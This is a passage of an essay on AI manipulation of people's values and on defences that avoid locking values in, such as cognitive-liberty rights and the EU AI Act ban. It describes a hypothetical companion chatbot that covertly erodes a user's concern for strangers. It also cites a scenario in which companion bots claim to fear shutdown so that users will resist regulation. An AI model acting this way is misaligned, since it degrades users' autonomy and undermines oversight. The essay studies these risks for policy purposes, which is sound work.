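# Defenses against AI manipulation of human values that do not lock values in

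## Value manipulation and the argument for fixing values early

Value manipulation means changing what a person cares about by bypassing or exploiting their judgment, rather than by giving them reasons they can assess. Cults and propaganda ministries have long practiced it, but doing it well used to take a skilled person a lot of time per victim. AI systems that hold long private conversations with millions of people may remove that limit. One possible response is value lock-in, which means fixing a set of values in AI systems or institutions so that they become very hard or impossible to change, and therefore to manipulate.

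Locking in values to prevent manipulation would also stop people from changing their minds for good reasons. Other defenses would protect people's values but leave people free to change them. Candidates include legal rights over one's own mind, limits on persuasive AI, personal AI advisors that screen attempts at influence, protection of shared information, and arrangements that let people deliberate away from the competition for money and power. How much these defenses are worth depends on what counts as manipulation and on how strong the case for lock-in is without them.

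### Manipulation, honest persuasion and ordinary change

In a hypothetical case, a woman who lives alone talks every evening to a companion chatbot, an AI product that plays the part of a friend. At the start of the year she cares about strangers. She gives monthly to a malaria charity abroad, and news of a distant flood upsets her. The chatbot never argues with her about this. Its replies are warm when she talks about her own town and church, and slightly flat when she talks about anybody else. It also brings up true stories about outsiders letting her people down, usually when she is lonely. After a year she cares only about her in-group. She has cancelled the donation, and she tells a friend who asks why that strangers are not her concern.

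*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Google DeepMind, divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behavior, beliefs or preferences by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is likely to have the same kind of effect, but by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Both definitions include preferences, so they apply to value manipulation and cover more than the large body of research on AI and misinformation.

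El-Sayed and colleagues also adopt the ethicist Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between reason-bypassing influence, which works outside a person's awareness, and reason-countering influence, which triggers an emotion or desire that she notices but that overrides her considered judgment. The chatbot's cooling tone is reason-bypassing, and the well-timed stories on lonely evenings probably involve both kinds of influence.

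Changing one detail of this case can make it something other than value manipulation. If the chatbot falsely told her that the charity's directors steal the money, it would be manipulating her through deception, but it would change a belief rather than her values. She would still care about children with malaria, and audited accounts could bring the donation back. If the chatbot instead argued openly that people owe more to those near them, answered her objections and told her who disagrees, and she came to agree, it would have persuaded her honestly, even though the charity would still lose its donation. If no chatbot were involved, and her concern shrank to her household after she had a child and her mother fell ill, that would be ordinary moral change that nobody steered.

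These cases can therefore be told apart only by how the change came about, not by the cancelled donation. Honest persuasion can still end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. On many of the accounts they review, the process of manipulation does some harm whatever the outcome, because it fails to respect the person's autonomy.

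They concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound health evidence and also shame the client in the same session. Long conversations with an AI system make the distinction even harder to apply, because the system can adjust to every reply, the shifts can be too small to notice, and people review only a small fraction of the transcripts. An auditor who read only one evening of the woman's log, whichever evening it was, would find nothing to object to.

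No one has to intend the result, either. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the period of the GPT-3 language model, warns that training on naive customer feedback tends to produce sycophantic systems, which tell people what they want to hear. The company behind the chatbot may simply have rewarded long sessions, and warmth about the in-group happened to lengthen them. Some definitions of manipulation require intent, but the definition from El-Sayed and colleagues depends on what an output is likely to do, so it is more useful for AI systems.

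A natural way to settle hard cases is reflective endorsement, meaning approval of a change in one's values after informed and unpressured thought about how it came about. Someone could show the woman the full log, explain how training shaped the replies, give her a month away from the app, and then ask whether she stands by her new outlook. This helps, but she would be judging partly by her new values. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the far future, describes the extreme form of this problem in people who can edit their own preferences. A person might choose to have the desire to obey a religious teacher, and also the desire to keep that desire. A year of conversation has a much weaker effect, but loyalty to an in-group often comes with suspicion of anyone who questions it, so she may distrust a friend who shows her the chat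 log.

### How firmly values can be fixed

Forethought takes its definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, global value lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have adopted many different values before then, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it. The definition is imprecise, since nobody can say exactly how much narrowing is enough. It usefully covers rulers who could change their minds but never do.

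Lock-in comes in degrees. A law requiring companion chatbots to stay neutral on moral questions is a weak form, since the next parliament can repeal it. An entrenched constitution is stronger because amending it takes a large majority, and courts apply it in the meantime. Forethought gives the example of the liberal values in the US Constitution, which have lasted more than 250 years in modified but recognizable form.

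At the far end is an AI system whose whole purpose is to enforce fixed values for good. Forethought describes how a dominant world power could set one up after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can:

- The power trains an AGI to understand a constitution, however complex, and to have its enforcement as a goal.
- It gives that AGI the means of enforcement, either by letting it run the country or by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that do not.
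- It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them.
- It reloads the original from time to time, to check that later versions, which go on learning, have kept to their first goals.

Human constitutions become less binding over time because their founders die and later generations reinterpret the text. Under this scheme, the founding interpreter would always be available. No such system exists, and the scheme assumes that engineers can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, which they do not yet know how to do reliably.

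Weak forms of lock-in can also grow into strong ones. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for twenty, and then use the twenty to gain forty. Forethought calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". The set of locked-in values may grow in a similar way, if a world that commits to only a few minimal moral norms finds that they lead to more. Anyone who proposes a temporary freeze on values therefore has to explain what will end it.

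### The argument

The case for early lock-in joins several claims that writers on AI more often make separately:

1. Persuasive AI systems will be able to change what people value, as well as what they believe.
2. The changes will serve whoever controls the systems.
3. If moral anti-realism is true, no moral fact will pull values back afterwards.
4. Nothing short of lock-in will protect the values people have now.
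5. So people should fix their values first, before such systems are in wide use.

Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people or other agents value. The argument for fixing values early also depends on the unstated claim that present values are worth protecting as they are.

The claim about capability is plausible, though the history of mass persuasion gives it only modest support. *Risks from AI persuasion* cites figures according to which about 5% of Americans changed their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and studies of propaganda that found effects of one or two percentage points of the vote, mostly from slight exposure. It also argues that easy tricks for persuading people should be rare, because people whom any stranger could talk into things would have fared badly during evolution. But short contact with strangers is the wrong comparison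 for a companion chatbot. Friends and partners probably sway people far more than advertisements do, and the supply of human hours has limited that kind of influence. The essay describes a moderately persuasive companion as one that, after some months, affects the opinions of half its users about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, with its owner choosing the opinions. It also estimates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute training chats, after each of which the developer can ask the person what they now think.

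It is less clear who would gain from manipulation than the argument suggests. Advertisers and governments are the obvious candidates, and *Risks from AI persuasion* imagines companions that are free to users because marketers pay to have them promote products. Sycophantic systems, however, mostly reinforce what users already think, without anyone in particular intending it. The AI itself could also benefit. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* raises the possibility that an AI system with unusual values would promote them openly, through writing, video and social media, because it would prefer a partial shift in human values to a slim chance of seizing power. If its arguments were honest, this would not be manipulation. These cases make the claim about controllers too narrow, but they offer little reassurance to anyone worried about present values.

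A moral realist can worry about manipulation nearly as much as an anti-realist. If there are moral facts, and strangers matter as much as neighbors, then a population that a chatbot has talked out of caring about strangers has made a mistake. People might later discover it through inquiry, as they have discovered mistakes in astronomy. If there are no moral facts, nothing outside people's attitudes would draw them back. Even if moral facts exist, though, they can correct only people who look for them and are moved by them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* doubts that people would converge on promoting what is good, even under reasonably good conditions, and rejects the arguments for expecting convergence that rest on current moral agreement and past moral progress.

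Anti-realists can still say that the woman has gone wrong. *On the limits of idealized values* examines idealizing subjectivism, the view that what is valuable for a person depends on the attitudes she would have under better conditions, for example if she understood more and were free of some distorting emotion. Her present attitudes can then be wrong by a standard that comes from her. The essay leaves open whether the view can deliver everything that makes it attractive. One difficulty is that someone has to decide which conditions count as better, and a manipulator could try to influence that decision.

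Anti-realists disagree about whether they would lose anything through lock-in. Some judge the future only by what they care about now. By that standard, a successor who cares about other things is worse, so locking values in early looks prudent. *moral progress vs the simple passage of time* gives this side some support. It addresses quasi-realists, who speak of moral truth and progress while grounding both in human attitudes, and argues from a toy model in which norms spread because they sound good and feel good. Future norms would then be better in some ways and worse in others, and present people would have no reason to defer to them. Other anti-realists hold their present views provisionally and value what they would come to think after learning more and talking it over, so lock-in would destroy something they already care about. The philosopher William MacAskill, in passages quoted in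 *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, wants humanity to spend many centuries on such questions before taking an irreversible step, and he counts persuasion based on reason, reflection and empathy among the main ways in which moral views improve. Anti-realists can want this too. For those who do, the woman's chatbot and the constitution-enforcing AGI do similar damage, since both stop her from thinking for herself.

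The fourth premise, that nothing short of lock-in will protect present values, is the one the defenses contest. One reason to believe it comes from Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, who argues that AI systems will find it easier to learn to manipulate people than to protect them. Forethought remarks that a failure to lock in one's values "might seem morally reckless", because a fascist regime could take over later, but also notes that a fascist could reason the same way about liberal democracy. Any faction could therefore use the argument to justify locking in its own values early, and the first to succeed might have values that nobody else wants.

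People may also act on this premise without weighing it. In the pessimistic scenario of *Risks from AI persuasion*, fear of disinformation makes people eager to use each new technique for locking in beliefs, on themselves and on their children, and ideological groups end up almost completely cut off from one another. The essay lists alternatives. Developers could decline to build highly persuasive systems, societies could ban or label manipulative ones, individuals could use AI filters, and people could get better tools for checking whether they are talking to a human. If some combination of these works well enough, the fourth premise is false and the conclusion no longer follows, whatever the truth about moral facts. How well they must work depends partly on how the downsides of lock-in compare with the risks of leaving values open to change.

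### Five tests for a defense

A defense weakens the case for lock-in to the extent that it passes the following tests.

1. **Does it cover values as well as facts?** Every story the chatbot told was true. A fact-checker would have passed the whole year's log.
2. **Does it work against an attacker more capable than the target?** Lessons in critical thinking may help the woman against a clumsy salesman. They will probably help much less against a system that has a year of her confidences to work from.
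3. **Can it be in place in time?** Replika, a companion app, already claimed seven million users when *Risks from AI persuasion* appeared, though the essay guessed that far fewer were active. Forethought suggests that the point of no return for lock-in could come well before the technology for permanent enforcement exists.
4. **Can the damage be undone?** A false belief about the charity yields to evidence. Someone who has stopped caring about strangers may see nothing to repair, so a remedy that waits for her complaint will wait a long time.
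5. **Does it leave room for an honest change of mind?** A filter that blocked every argument against helping strangers would have saved the donation. It would also have kept her from hearing a philosopher who had good reasons for favoring those close to her.

The second and fifth tests are in tension. The simplest protection against a very capable persuader is to block anything that might change the user's values, which locks them in on a small scale. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, even an effort to make AI systems strictly truthful carries some of this risk, because whoever decides what counts as true or neutral may build in current assumptions.

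## Legal rights to cognitive liberty

Cognitive liberty is a proposed right to control one's own mind, free of interference. It would forbid others from tampering with the woman's concern for strangers, but she could still give that concern up if she came to think it mistaken. Most of its advocates, however, were thinking of brain implants and brain-reading headsets rather than chatbots, and the laws passed so far have the same focus.

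### The case for the right

The usual argument for legally protecting the mind starts from the right to bodily integrity. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, imagine an intruder who sneaks into a bedroom and injects a sleeping woman with a little sterile saline. She notices no effect, but the intruder has still wronged her, and not only by entering her room. The right to bodily integrity explains this further wrong, since it forbids significant interference with a person's body without her consent. Baroness Hale, an English judge, has called it the most important of civil rights. The law has no equally clear rule against interfering with a person's mind.

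The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel drew attention to this gap in a 2014 article that Douglas and Forsberg call seminal. They point out that cutting another person's hair may be a crime, while deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. They imagine a government with new tools that can change people's desires and beliefs without pain, bodily injury or lengthy indoctrination. It seems obvious to them that no government should be free to do this, so they conclude that people must have a right against it. They call it a right to mental self-determination and would enforce it against private parties as well as the state. Their examples include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant and an online store that uses subliminal images.

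Douglas and Forsberg think this argument is too quick. States may have reason to keep out of people's minds only because interfering usually does more harm than good, and that would not require a special right. Their more careful argument compares two well-meaning baristas. One slips a mild, fast-acting antidepressant into the coffee of a customer who looks gloomy. The other slips a mild asthma drug into the coffee of a customer who looks wheezy. Both interfere with the customer's body to about the same degree, and both customers feel better for a few hours. Yet the antidepressant seems the more serious wrong, or at least a different kind of wrong, and a separate duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain the difference. Douglas and Forsberg do not claim that this is enough to justify a legal right, but it does show that many people already accept such a duty, even where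 the interference is pleasant and causes no injury.

Other advocates point to the pace of technology. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, whose 2017 proposal Douglas and Forsberg also discuss, note that rapid progress in genetics led to international declarations that created new rights, such as the right not to know one's own genetic information. They expect brain technology to require something similar. Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University who wrote *The Battle for Your Brain*, told Nautilus that the chance to recognize cognitive liberty will pass quickly if people do not take it. Reason's *Who Owns Your Brain Data?* summarizes the right she has in mind as letting people track and alter their own brains but not trespass on anyone else's.

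The right also protects against some forms of lock-in. A government that tried to fix its citizens' values in place by working directly on their minds would violate it, just as a manipulative company would.

### Four claims under one name

"Cognitive liberty" bundles together several claims that would give the woman different kinds of protection.

| Claim | What it covers | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
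| Freedom of thought | Thinking what one likes, without punishment, forced disclosure or impermissible alteration | Applies if "thought" includes what she cares about and if the chatbot's methods count as manipulation |
| Mental privacy | Keeping others from reading or inferring one's mental states without permission | Could stop the company from using what it knows about her lonely evenings |
| Mental integrity | Freedom from significant interference with one's mind without consent | The closest fit, if it covers talk as well as drugs and devices |
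| Self-determination | Deciding for oneself what is in one's mind, including by changing it | Protects her choice to use the chatbot, and any change of values she seeks on purpose |

Writers define these rights differently. Douglas and Forsberg use "mental integrity" to mean freedom from interference, while Ienca and Andorno use it to mean protection against mental harm. Ienca and Andorno also propose a right against interference, but it covers only coercive or unconsented uses of neurotechnology, so it would not help the woman. Bublitz defines the right much more broadly. *Critical Reflections on the Need for a Right to Mental Self-Determination*, a chapter that questions whether the law needs such a right, quotes his definition, under which people have a claim against others altering their minds by any means.

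The meaning of "thought" matters even more for value manipulation. Farahany uses the word only for mental products with rich content, not for emotions, inclinations or preferences. The woman's fading concern for strangers looks more like a preference, so a freedom of thought defined this way might not cover it. Farahany can still turn to other parts of cognitive liberty. In Thought Economics' *A new dawn of brain tracking and hacking is coming*, she says that freedom of thought and mental privacy overlap, and that she prefers to keep freedom of thought narrow. Other scholars refuse to separate thoughts from emotions, because emotions incline a mind to think one thing rather than another. They have the better argument on value manipulation, because a right that covered the woman's belief about the charity's accounts but not her reason for giving would miss most of what the chatbot did.

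### What existing law protects

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding United Nations treaty, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Lawyers divide these freedoms into an inner and an outer part. Governments may never interfere with the inner part, even in a public emergency, but they may restrict the outer part, such as public worship, when a law provides for it and safety, health or the rights of others require it.

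*Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) gives the fullest account of the right to freedom of thought. Ahmed Shaheed was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert who reports to the organization. He describes his account as the first attempt within the UN system to set out the whole content of the right. He proposes that the right has four parts: nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts, or alter their thoughts impermissibly, and states may also have to maintain conditions in which people can think freely.

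The main difficulty is deciding when an alteration is impermissible. Shaheed collects three kinds from the scholarly literature. Coercion uses force, threats or penalties such as loss of schooling or medical care. Modification directly changes the chemistry or functioning of the brain without free and informed consent. Manipulation works by taking control of psychological processes, and is the only kind that fits a chatbot. Shaheed reports growing support among legal scholars for including it. He also records that the drafters of the Covenant did not want the word "coercion" to cover moral or intellectual persuasion. A person who argues openly with the woman about her duties to strangers therefore does not violate Article 18.

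Freedom of thought has rarely been applied, despite its strong legal protection. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, has with one possible exception decided such cases under other rights, and Shaheed finds that the European Court of Human Rights also avoids the question. He cites a description of freedom of thought as the only human right without any real application. The strength of the protection is probably part of the reason. Because the right is absolute, a judge cannot weigh it against other interests. If she rules that a common advertising method violates freedom of thought, she cannot allow that method even for a good cause. It is safer for her to decide the case on privacy or free expression, where she can balance interests.

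A few authorities have gone further and applied older law to persuasion by software, with no brain device involved. The Constitutional Court of Spain held that political microtargeting, the use of personal data to tailor messages to individuals or small groups, threatened the constitutional principle of ideological freedom. It implicitly agreed with the country's ombudsman that such messages could manipulate political opinions. The UN's Committee on the Rights of the Child has urged states to prohibit digital practices that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought, including automated systems that affect their emotions.

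### The newer laws on brains and brain data

Since about 2020, lawmakers have concentrated on neurotechnology, devices that measure or alter brain and nervous system activity. Chile acted first, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a US company that sells brain-reading headsets, to delete the brain data it had collected from a former senator. The ruling shows that a national court can enforce such a right against a foreign company. But the dispute was about who could keep the recordings, and the senator did not have to prove that the headset had changed his mind.

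Four US states had passed laws protecting neural data by November 2025, according to InfoCom's *Unesco* (2025), a Greek news report. They include California, Colorado and Montana. Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a federal bill, the MIND Act, in September 2025. The state laws apply to information taken from the nervous system, so they don't cover transcripts of a person's private conversations, although a year of these probably reveals more about that person's values than a headset could.

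The broadest of the new instruments is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2025. *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology*, an article by Curtis, a UNESCO official, lists mental privacy and cognitive liberty among the principles it affirms. A draft clause quoted by The Sociable would rule out using neurotechnology for undue influence, and InfoCom notes that the guidelines also address companies that might promote products to people in their dreams. But the Recommendation is about neurotechnology, and a chatbot on an ordinary phone does not measure or stimulate the brain. The Recommendation also has no binding legal force, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* points out.

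The UN Secretary-General's report of October 2026 is even narrower, focusing mainly on the use of neurotechnology by police, courts and prisons. As an example of such use, Moens reports in *UN warns against technology used to read citizens' minds* that Indian police have spent two decades using a brainwave test with little scientific basis to judge whether suspects took part in crimes. The UN report recommends treating thoughts as highly sensitive personal data and, according to allAfrica, prohibiting coercive and abusive uses of the technology. These protections would cover brain scans of suspects but not persuasion by an AI companion.

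These laws could cover conversations if they defined thought more broadly. Some of the people Shaheed consulted argue that diaries, search histories and the contents of a phone can be part of a person's thinking rather than a record of it. If so, the woman's evening chats might deserve the same protection as her unspoken thoughts. Shaheed sees complications, since absolute protection for search histories would prevent criminal courts from accessing them. Even this extension would mainly protect her from people reading the chats, and would not obviously protect her from the AI she is chatting with.

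### The companion chatbot in court

Suppose the woman reads how the company trained its chatbot, recognizes herself in the account, and decides to sue. She first needs a law to sue under. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, as Bublitz explains in the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interview *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*. It obliges governments to protect people from such practices. She could complain that her government failed to protect her, or sue the company if the national legislature had made interference with minds a civil wrong. Suppose it has, and that the statute bans significant manipulation without consent.

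The court must then decide whether the chatbot manipulated her. Shaheed suggests four considerations, and they produce a mixed picture:

- **Consent.** She agreed to the company's terms and enjoyed the conversations. Nobody asked her to agree to a change in what she cares about.
- **Concealment.** A reasonable person would probably not notice that replies about foreigners were slightly flatter than replies about neighbors.
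- **Power.** The company can compare the effects of different replies across all its users. She sees only her own conversation.
- **Harm.** She may be no worse off. Most of the loss falls on children who go without malaria treatment, and they are not parties to the case. Some commentators treat harm as something that makes manipulation worse rather than as a condition for it.

*Protecting Minds* (2026), a later book by Douglas, who co-wrote the barista example, offers a sharper test. It holds that the right covers some actions that alter mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the alteration. The right can cover purely psychological influence, such as conditioning through loot boxes, the randomized rewards in computer games. The chatbot's tone seems to qualify, because warmth after one topic and flatness after another would have moved her in the same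 direction whether or not strangers deserve her help.

The stories about outsiders are harder to classify. A true story about a betrayal gives her a weak reason for caution, but the influence comes from choosing only such stories and telling them on lonely evenings. The company's lawyers would point out that every sentence was true and that she could have stopped reading. Douglas and Forsberg themselves doubt that giving someone a persuasive argument infringes mental integrity, even without their consent. Under a statute of this kind, she would have a reasonable case about the tone but a much weaker one about the stories.

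Even if she wins that point, she has to prove that the chatbot caused the change. People's concern for strangers sometimes shrinks for other reasons. In an invented example, 100,000 people who care about strangers use this chatbot for a year, and 30,000 of them stop caring. In a similar group using a neutral chatbot, 20,000 stop. The company has changed the values of about 10,000 people, but if the court knows only these totals, the chance that it changed any particular one of the 30,000 is about one in three. Many civil courts require a claim to be more likely true than false, so all 30,000 could lose, including the 10,000 whose claims are correct. When totals like these are the only evidence, individual claims succeed only if the product more than doubles the usual rate.

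Her transcripts may improve her odds if they show her views changing soon after particular replies. A court could also order the company to disclose the results of its tests on users. A regulator would have an easier task because it could rely on the total of 10,000 without identifying the people included in it.

The last problem is the remedy. A court can award money, order the company to change the product, or make it delete her data, but it cannot order her to care about strangers again. If the state tried to restore her old values without her agreement, it would violate the right she is suing to protect. The most it could reasonably do is make the company pay for the time away and independent help that reflective endorsement needs, and then accept whatever she decides. That could help a plaintiff who already suspects something has gone wrong.

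### The victim who does not object

Many people in her position would never see a lawyer. The chatbot has changed the standard by which the woman judges her own life, so she thinks her life has improved over the year. A fraud victim can usually be shown the missing money, but this woman sees no loss in the donation she no longer makes, because she now considers that money well saved. Even if a friend persuaded her to go to court, she might testify for the company.

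Her endorsement could mean that she has thought about the matter and accepts the change, or that the manipulation worked thoroughly. A court cannot tell which from her testimony alone. It also cannot simply let someone else bring the claim, because her friend has suffered no legal injury and the charity had no right to her next donation.

Criminal law offers one way around this, since a prosecutor does not always need the victim's cooperation. Douglas and Forsberg leave open whether a right to mental integrity should take the form of a civil claim or a criminal offence. French criminal law, in a rule developed with cults in mind, already punishes people who exploit someone's weakness or psychological subjection to lead her into something seriously harmful to herself. The chatbot company would probably escape liability under this rule because the harm must be to the victim herself, and a person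 who stops giving to charity keeps more of her money.

A more serious danger is that a government with the power to protect contented people from their own values could treat any convert or dissenter as a victim of manipulation. Shaheed's report lists anti-conversion measures alongside coercive conversion as threats to freedom of thought, and it describes the detention of Uighurs and other minorities in China's Xinjiang region. The Chinese government reportedly presents this "re-education" as a way to cleanse people of extreme religious ideologies. Officials running such a program can always treat detainees' objections as a symptom of the influence the program is meant to remove.

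The safest rule would depend on the method of influence, not on the values that result. A regulator could penalize a company for covertly conditioning its users, and the penalty would be the same if the chatbot had made the woman more generous to foreigners. Shaheed allows for this, noting that an influence that undermines rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought even if it leads to a commonly accepted good. Nobody would have to decide whether she ought to care about strangers. The rule would deter companies from doing the same to others, but it would not undo the change in her values.

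### Objections and replies

Bublitz, who did much to start the debate, now opposes new rights specific to neurotechnology. In his 2025 interview he calls the idea misguided because it implies that existing rights are insufficient, and he would rather strengthen freedom of thought and mental integrity. Istace similarly argues in *Protecting the mental realm* that scholars should examine what human rights law already offers before they claim that it has gaps. Farahany takes a middle position, proposing one new right and updated versions of privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. New, explicit rules may well be worth having for brain data, but Bublitz's approach looks stronger for persuasion. Article 18 does not mention any technology, so a court could apply it to a chatbot today, whereas a law about neural data would need rewriting first.

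The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Douglas and Forsberg admit that specifying the scope of a right to mental integrity will be immensely difficult, and Shaheed leaves the line between influence and manipulation to case-by-case assessment. Defenders can reply that courts have made workable law out of broad ideas before, such as "reasonable care," which was also imprecise when judges began to use it. But judges developed it through many cases, and hardly any cases have dealt with freedom of thought. Companies would spend years not knowing what the law forbids, and cautious ones might remove honest arguments about morality from their products along with the manipulation.

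This uncertainty makes the conflict with free expression worse. Shaheed quotes the US Supreme Court's remark that "speech is the beginning of thought", and he accepts that restrictions on expression may stifle the development of ideas. A broad ban on persuasive chatbots could therefore restrict the freedom it is meant to protect, since the woman may also want to test her views against a machine that argues well. The experts he consulted caution against hasty laws that prohibit every kind of thought alteration. A right that covers only hidden methods avoids much of this problem because it leaves anyone free to argue openly for any conclusion. It would also do little about the chatbot's one-sided selection of true stories. This gap matters, but newspapers and campaigners select true stories every day, and a law broad enough to stop the chatbot would let governments act against them too.

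Rights also develop slowly. The Covenant dates from 1966, and 55 years later Shaheed still found freedom of thought "largely underdeveloped and poorly understood". Spain's ruling on microtargeting shows that an old principle can sometimes apply to a new technique without new legislation. Still, courts normally act after someone has used the technique, and people can adopt a companion chatbot much faster than a court can decide an appeal.

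A legal right offers little protection against governments and foreign attackers. A government that manipulates its citizens often controls the courts that would hear their complaints, and absolute legal protection did not prevent the practices Shaheed describes in Xinjiang. Chile could reach Emotiv because the company sold its headset openly, but the victims of a covert foreign influence campaign may never learn who ran it. Advocates can reply that the right still gives governments a reason to act against the domestic companies that carry such campaigns, though this helps only where the government itself is willing to obey the law.

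Many of these weaknesses come from relying on victims to complain. Shaheed's recommendations to technology companies avoid this problem. He asks companies to consider how their products might violate freedom of thought, including when third parties use them, and to adopt alternatives that comply better with human rights. He also asks them to report regularly on the problems they find and to enable independent research. For the companion chatbot, this could mean running thousands of simulated year-long conversations before release and measuring whether its warmth depends on whom the user is talking about. An outside researcher with access to the system could repeat the test and find a pattern that no user would notice in her own log. Nobody would have to prove what the chatbot did to one woman or persuade her that she had been wronged.

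Shaheed bases these duties on the UN's guiding principles for business, which companies can ignore unless a legislature turns them into law. Some legislatures have begun to regulate the systems themselves. The European Union has banned certain manipulative AI techniques, and new laws regulate companion chatbots.

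## Limits on building and deploying persuasive AI

A rule about how companies build and sell chatbots can take effect before anyone's values have changed. The woman with the companion chatbot would not have to notice that her concern for strangers was fading, find a lawyer, or prove what caused the change. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes suggests several such limits. Besides declining to build highly persuasive systems, developers could keep people from spending too much time with them, forbid customers to use their models for manipulation, and stop training on naive customer feedback.

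One of Barnes's arguments is that training AI to persuade is easier to scale up than training it to explain things correctly. To train a system to persuade, a developer only has to ask people afterwards whether it changed their minds, while training it to explain things correctly requires experts who can check the explanations. Barnes also expects a point of no return, after which whoever controls the persuasive systems can take over any effort to make AI truthful, so there may be a deadline for acting. In her pessimistic scenario, when companies face unwelcome regulation, their companion bots try to win users' sympathy by claiming to be afraid that the new rules will shut them down.

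The gap between persuading and explaining is probably widest for values. A commenter on the essay points out that people can easily report whether a philosophical argument persuaded them, but nobody has a good account of what makes such an argument correct. An expert can check an answer about malaria nets, but no one has an answer key for how much the woman owes to strangers. A rule that only requires AI systems to be truthful would therefore not prevent most manipulation of values.

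Barnes doubts that directly limiting the development of persuasive AI will work, because so many people are excited about building powerful AI. She is more hopeful about methods for telling manipulative systems from informative ones, which would let societies ban or label the manipulative ones. The European Union already bans some manipulative AI systems.

### The European ban, condition by condition

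Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited harmful manipulation by AI systems since February 2, 2025. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published two days later, explain how the Commission interprets the article but do not bind the courts. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice. A system violates the ban only if it meets four conditions, and the woman's chatbot easily meets some of them.

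The EU ban on manipulative AI applies only if a company has placed the system on the EU market, put it into service or used it. Selling a companion app is enough. Research before release is exempt, except for tests on the public in real-world conditions. The ban therefore limits deployment but leaves developers free to build a highly manipulative model and study it internally.

For the ban to apply, the system must also use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission interprets these terms broadly in its guidelines. Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, and the guidelines mention effects on how people form values as well as opinions. The chatbot's slightly flat tone about foreigners seems to qualify. A technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended it to be, since a system may pick up such techniques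 from its training data, or because manipulation earns good ratings from the people whose feedback trains it. The true stories about betrayal may count too. The guidelines draw on EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the customer's decision. The woman's claim in court was weakest on the chatbot's one-sided selection of stories, so here the ban could protect her better than a right to mental integrity would.

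The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision so much that they make one they otherwise would not have. Cancelling a donation is such a decision, but even a complete loss of concern falls outside the ban if it never leads to a decision. Regulators would usually consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider a particular person when the system tailors its manipulation to each user. They can act before the effect occurs if the system is clearly capable of causing it.

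The significant harm condition would probably save the company. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types. One of their examples closely resembles the woman's chatbot. In it, a companion app uses emotional cues to influence its users' feelings, dispositions and opinions, but the harm is emotional dependence, which may end in suicide or danger to other people. A change in values does not count as harm by itself, and the woman is content and has more money than before.

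The law counts harm to third parties, so a regulator could point to the children who go without malaria treatment. Suppose the chatbot led 10,000 people to stop giving $10 a month. The charity would lose $1.2 million a year. The guidelines treat the scale of a harm as relevant, but they also require the individual effects to be significant in each case, and $10 a month probably is not. The regulator would then have to show what the charity could no longer pay for and who suffered. Value manipulation often has small effects on many people, so the harm condition is poorly suited to it.

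Removing that condition could expose ordinary advertising and trivial tricks to very large fines. The guidelines also exempt lawful persuasion, in which a system is open about its objectives, gives accurate information and lets people judge it for themselves. They even allow a language-learning app to use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely consent. A chatbot that argued openly for putting one's neighbors first would be legal, so the ban still allows AI to change people's minds through honest persuasion.

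National authorities can act on their own initiative, and any person or organization with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The woman's friend or the charity could therefore start a case that the woman herself would never bring. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. The Commission's examples are hypothetical, and neither its guidelines nor Bundesnetzagentur's summary cites a company that has paid a fine for manipulation.

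Authorities may find older laws easier to use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act already regulate manipulation that relies on personal data or happens on online platforms. The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026 to address deceptive interface design, addictive features and unfair personalization. Existing consumer law requires proof only that a practice is likely to affect the average customer's decision about a transaction, not that it causes significant harm. Such rules would apply more easily to the tricks that keep the woman subscribed than to the ones that changed how she feels about foreigners.

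### Companions, children and elections

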